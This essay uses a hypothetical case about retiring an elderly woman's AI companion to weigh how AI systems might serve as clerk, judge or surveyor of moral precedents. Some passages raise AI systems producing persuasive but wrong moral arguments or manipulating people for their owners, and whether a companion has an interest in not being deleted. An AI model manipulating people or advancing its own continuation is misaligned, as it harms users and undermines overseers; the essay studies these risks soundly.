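Suppose Ruth is 79 and lives alone. Since a stroke two years ago, she has talked for hours each day with an AI companion that reminds her to take her pills, helps her practice speaking and knows her grandchildren's names. The company that runs it wants to retire the model because few people still use it. May the company switch the companion off?

Helen and Daniel sit on the panel that has to decide. Helen thinks only the interests of people and animals count, and that a companion has no interests. Daniel thinks the companion may have interests too, including in continuing to exist. Both accept two precedents about home care. An agency may not withdraw a carer overnight from a client who cannot manage alone, but it may withdraw one if it gives enough notice and provides a good replacement.

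Their verdicts depend on how the company does it. If the company stores the companion, it keeps the model's weights and the record of the companion's conversations with Ruth, so that someone could run the companion again.

| What the company does | Helen | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Switches it off overnight and deletes it | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gives Ruth six months' notice and a good replacement, and stores it | Permitted | Permitted |
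| Gives Ruth six months' notice and a good replacement, and deletes it | Permitted | Wrong |
| Waits until Ruth has died, then deletes it | Permitted | Wrong |
| Switches it off at once because it is urging Ruth to stop her pills, and stores it | Permitted | Permitted |

Helen and Daniel agree about notice and storage for different reasons. Helen accepts it because Ruth will be safe, and Daniel because the company could still undo it. Someone who thought a companion loses something just by not running would reject it, so the agreement depends on who is on the panel.

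### The clerk

As a clerk, the system would search the library and present what it found, and Helen and Daniel would decide. SIROCCO also left the verdict to people. The agreement stays intact because the parties still give every verdict, and any of them can read the precedents and reject a comparison.

The search for similar cases could itself distort the panel's verdict. Suppose the library contains a care home that took away a resident's dog and a manufacturer that stopped supporting an insulin pump. In both cases a dependent person loses something, but the dog has interests of its own and the pump does not. The panel will probably ask how the companion itself would fare if the dog case is listed first, but may never ask if the pump case is. A system that ranked cases by their wording, as Case Law Grounding does, might produce different lists depending on whether the company's lawyer wrote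 "companion" or "product".

The panel could let each party add precedents that the search missed. This takes time, and a clerk can save only some of it. If a panel spends half its time finding and reading precedents, even a perfect clerk could only double the number of cases the panel judges. At the pace of the National Commission's first months, that would mean six classes of case a year instead of three.

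### The judge

As a judge, the system would decide Ruth's case itself, along with the cases of everyone else whose companion the company wants to retire. It could rule on the day the request came in, and it would give patients in the same position the same verdict. Nobody on the panel would object if it forbade the company to switch Ruth's companion off overnight, since Helen and Daniel would both have forbidden it too.

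On deletion, however, any yes-or-no verdict contradicts one of them. The system would also be deciding for many patients at once, and a company with permission to delete could act before Daniel could appeal.

Caputo argues that AI models already act like judges, because they interpret language and choose among possible courses of action. In his simplified picture, a judge, like Dworkin's, turns to considerations such as justice or policy when several readings of the precedents fit equally well. So the less a case resembles its precedents, the more values matter. A system in this role would have the most discretion in the unfamiliar cases that a long reflection would keep producing.

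A method for limiting that discretion comes from legal positivism, the view that law gets its authority from social facts, such as a parliament's vote, and not from being morally right. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) starts from two problems that AI developers share with lawmakers: how to say what vague words like "fairness" mean in practice, and how to avoid shutting out other people's views of life and value. On the positivist theories he draws on, a democratic authority makes general rules, which gain specific content as they are applied to cases over time. People can then come to agree on what a rule means in practice while still disagreeing about values. He proposes using AI to create the cases.

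Suppose a parliament adopts the rule "a company that withdraws a service must take reasonable care of the people who depend on it". An AI system writes fifty versions of Ruth's case, with notice ranging from a day to a year, and members of the public judge them. Eventually everyone knows that two weeks' notice is too short and that six months with a good replacement is enough. Helen and Daniel can both accept this without saying anything about AI interests.

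The method works here because their dispute makes no difference to what Ruth needs. But the rule protects only "people", so it lets the company delete the companion, as Helen would. If the parliament had written "everyone affected", the cases would have to settle whether a companion is someone, and any verdict on deletion that settled this would contradict one of the two. Caputo's argument is therefore strong where people disagree about why a rule is good, but much weaker where they disagree about whom it protects. Hart, whom Caputo cites, gave a general reason for this weakness. People who make rules for the future do not know all the facts that will arise, and they have not fully settled their own aims. Legislators who had never heard of AI companions could not have intended to include or exclude them.

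Caputo also mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine in civil-law countries under which something like binding precedent emerges only after a long series of similar decisions. Under it, one machine verdict about Ruth would not bind the next case. The series would have to come from different judges, because many verdicts from the same model are closer to one opinion repeated.

### The surveyor

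As a surveyor, the system would report people's verdicts without giving its own. In Ruth's case, it could report that Helen and Daniel both accept six months' notice if the company stores the companion, but disagree about deletion because of the companion's own interests. It could find this out by changing one detail at a time, as GPT-4 did for the case repositories. Helen and Daniel both change their verdicts if the notice is cut to a day, but only Daniel changes his if "stores" becomes "deletes".

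Such a report can help people act without settling the theory. The company probably doesn't care whether Helen or Daniel is right. It wants to retire the model, and it can satisfy both of them by paying to store it. A judge that only had to answer whether the company may delete the model would never mention this option.

The agreement could still break if the reports are wrong. "Daniel would accept storage" is a prediction until somebody asks Daniel, and if the company acts on the prediction alone, nobody has agreed to anything. The risk is greater when one language model represents every side, as one did for all three theories in An and Du's experiment. The builders would also have to decide whether to report how many people hold each view. Readers may treat a report with numbers as a vote, but without them a view that hardly anyone holds looks as common as one that nearly everyone holds.

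Feng and colleagues hope that a case repository can both supply precedents and be a medium in which individuals and communities reason morally about AI. They also ask how an AI system can seek democratic input without reconciling people's views on subjects where that would be inappropriate, such as religion. A surveyor suits this aim better than a judge because it reports the views separately. Feng and colleagues suggest that communities could use Pol.is, an online platform for finding consensus, to write cases and vote on which ones are relevant to them. They also mention Goldilocks, a method for recording how uncertain each person is about a judgment.

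The legal experts reasoned together by commenting on each other's explanations. The public's task is much more limited, because workers only rate responses and edit cases. This collects people's opinions, but it gives Helen no chance to hear why Daniel objects to deletion. The tools for deliberation were still only planned when the paper appeared, so the National Commission remains better evidence of what such conversations can achieve.

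### Unfamiliar cases and unreliable judges

In every role, the system would hand some cases back to people, on the assumption that people will judge them reasonably well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has questioned this since at least 2018 in posts listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai sees no reason to expect better of human values. People formed their moral judgments in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their answers may be close to random.

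Dai worries that even an AI system with good aims could take people outside that range. It could give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them pleasures they cannot resist. While trying to help, it could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other systems might do this on purpose for their owners. He thinks these systems would have an advantage over any defense, because it is easy to measure whether someone has adopted a new value and hard to tell manipulation from a useful discussion.

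One of his examples is close to Ruth's case. A player finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never plans to resume it? Does it matter if other copies, with the same creatures, are running elsewhere? Refusing to shut anything down is also risky, because if shutting down would do no wrong, the player wastes resources that could have done some good. Daniel's verdict on storage relies on the same untested intuition about saving. The home-care precedents cannot test that intuition, because human carers cannot be saved and stored.

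Some AI safety researchers replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly, and so notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has also worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Another critic trusted gut feelings more than reflection, since it takes a grand theory to convince someone that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age. Dai responded that intuition and reasoning should check each other, although both can be wrong in the same direction.

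A more basic objection is that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard. If Daniel's values rank two alien situations in some order, there may be nothing that would make that ranking mistaken. Dai has no formal answer, but he finds values that people learned in familiar situations, or can support with deep philosophical reasons, less arbitrary than the results of extending those values at random. This intuition is open to the same doubt, but most people who want a long reflection probably share it. They would have little reason to reflect if they did not think some of today's verdicts might be mistakes.

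Dai's worry is a reason not to treat a verdict as settled just because people agree on it. People can draw on centuries of experience when they agree about pond rescues, but they have no experience with stored companions. A library could record how familiar each case was to the people who judged it.

### Keeping options open

If people may be wrong about unfamiliar cases, they have reason to prefer verdicts they can undo. This is close to MacAskill's position in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which describes the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a condition from which society could steer itself somewhere good. He compares humanity to travelers lost in a wilderness, who may not know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. He argues that earlier generations' utopias look terrible to their descendants and that ours will too. He would therefore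 keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organize public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, add that people can do lasting damage to the future without anything like extinction, because values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in.

A case library seems to suit this aim, since it lets people act now without settling on a moral theory. But MacAskill also wants the arrangements for deliberation to be hard to overturn, and a library that is hard to overturn might itself become a form of lock-in. To satisfy both demands, the procedure should be stable and the verdicts easy to change.

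Even that may be harder than it sounds. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Similarly, the world might agree only to a minimal set of norms, which could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in that nobody had planned. A short list of agreed verdicts is one such set of norms.

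MacAskill thinks the same process can work in humanity's favor. A one-month pause in developing the most advanced AI would give decision-makers time to see whether they need another month. A worldwide convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. Each decision about how long to continue would draw on what people had learned by then. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, pointed out that a series of ever longer constitutions could equally be a gradual slide into lock-in. That depends on whether people could still refuse the next renewal.

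In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill also says that when people bring moral questions to AI systems, he wants the systems to have broad prosocial drives, such as helping users reflect on their values and consider the consequences for others, but not to promote a particular moral view. That rules out a system that acts as a judge on contested cases, but allows one that acts as a clerk or a surveyor. It does not settle Ruth's case, because a system that reminds the company to consider the consequences for others has to either include the companion among the others or leave it out.

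### Abstaining, and deciding what is contested

Since a verdict on a contested case always contradicts one party, a system meant to preserve the agreement has to recognize such cases and abstain on them. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that AI systems used in general settings will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, and that no goal their developers specify in advance will be correct everywhere. He therefore wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations. Researchers have studied this widely for tasks such as classifying images, but less for AI systems that act on their own.

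Ruth's case might well trigger such a detector, but abortion would not, because it is one of the most familiar moral questions. The builders would therefore also need the parties' objections, which a detector of unfamiliar cases cannot supply.

If the system abstains, somebody still has to decide what to do about Ruth in the meantime. The company controls the companion and may delete it before the panel meets. The builders would therefore need an interim rule, such as "keep it running, or store it, until people decide". This rule is itself a verdict of sorts, because it protects what Daniel cares about at the company's expense, and Helen might reasonably ask for a time limit.

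Whoever decides what counts as contested also has a great deal of power. Suppose the builders list ten parties, and each would object to 5 percent of the system's verdicts, independently of the others. If one objection makes a case contested, the system returns 40 percent of cases to people. If it takes two, the system returns 9 percent. With twenty parties and a threshold of one objection, it returns 64 percent. So someone who controls the list and the threshold largely determines how many cases people decide for themselves, without giving a verdict. A company could remove Daniel's view from the list on the ground that no reasonable person holds it. But if every objection counted, a small group could stop the system from deciding anything.

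MacAskill gives reasons not to leave this to the developers. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflection. People with great power also stop hearing objections from equals. Instead, the parties could register their own objections in a public list and be required to renew them from time to time. Somebody would still have to decide who may register objections, but at least everyone could see the decision.

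### Decisions that nobody can undo

The system could let the company switch off and store the companion, but leave any decision to delete it to people. This follows from the aim of keeping options open and gives Daniel the protection he most wants.

Most decisions are irreversible for someone. Ruth is 79 and cannot get back a year spent without a companion who helps her speak. Refusing to decide can also be irreversible, as when a patient gets worse while a panel considers a treatment. The builders would have to say how large a loss counts and for whom, and Helen and Daniel would disagree, because only Daniel's list includes the loss of the companion. Small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Each stored companion could in principle run again, but once ten thousand are stored, there may be nobody left who would pay to run them.

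A system can also have great influence without any formal say. In the transcript of 80,000 Hours' interview with MacAskill, Wiblin imagines the head of an AI company asking the company's AI whether to launch a product early, despite worries that it is catastrophically misaligned. The head of the company would make the decision, but might well follow the advice. For decisions like this, a system that acts as a clerk and sets out precedents is safer than one that recommends an answer, though people will decide more slowly, and sometimes worse, than they would with a recommendation.

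### Several models, trained differently

Several models can check each other, because a case they disagree on is a good candidate for abstention. This check depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict on 10 percent of cases that have an answer acceptable to all parties. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 percent of these cases, and they disagree on 27 percent.

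Suppose instead that the models learned from much the same web text, and that this text misleads all three on the same 5 percent of cases. Each is still wrong on 10 percent of cases in total, and its other errors are independent. All three are now wrong together on about 5 percent of cases, fifty times as many as before. They disagree on only 14 percent, so people get about half as many cases back, and a builder who judged the arrangement by how few cases people got back would think it had improved.

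The three models therefore need different training text and different judges; coming from different companies isn't enough. Only a few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch. A cheaper approximation is to train copies of one starting model on verdicts from different parties, but all the copies would then share that model's errors. A company with a stake in the verdicts could also choose three models that share its view.

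### Recorded dissent

If a majority of the panel lets the company delete the companion, the library should also show that Daniel thought this was wrong. A later panel could then find all the verdicts that depended on ignoring a companion's interests and reconsider them together, which may well be necessary. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI rights and welfare will probably become a mainstream issue within five years, though almost no one takes it seriously now.

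Recording the reasons as well would make such searches more accurate, but it could also make agreement harder. The National Commission's members agreed about cases but disagreed about the reasons. If Helen and Daniel had to publish their reasons each time, each might start defending a theory when they could have quietly settled for storage. The panel could keep the reasons sealed until someone reopens the case. Recording dissent also gives the losing side something to cite when it refuses to comply, and it can reveal people's religious or political convictions. If Dai is right that manipulation is easier than defending against it, a public list of who disagreed, and why, would also help anyone who wanted to change those people's minds.

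### Review dates

A review date makes a verdict lapse unless people renew it. The permission to switch off Ruth's companion might last five years, and by then more people may have a considered view about AI interests. Reviews also put the burden on those who want to keep a verdict, which makes it harder for a minimal norm to become permanent unnoticed.

The company would dislike this, since its permission might not last and it would have to store companions in the meantime. Another commenter on MacAskill's post warned that opponents of pauses may see a short, renewable pause as the start of an endless one, and the company might see temporary storage the same way.

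The main drawback is the amount of work. Suppose people decide 200 contested cases a year and review each one every five years. After twenty years, they would have 800 reviews a year on top of the 200 new cases. After a century, they would have 4,000. Doubling the interval each time a verdict survives a review, from five years to ten, twenty and forty, would reduce that to 800.

But this schedule follows the same pattern as lock-in escape velocity, since each renewal gives a verdict a longer period without challenge, and the oldest verdicts would come from the people who knew least about AI companions. Capping the interval at twenty years would add 400 reviews a year, for a total of 1,200, and give every generation at least one chance to reject each verdict it had inherited.
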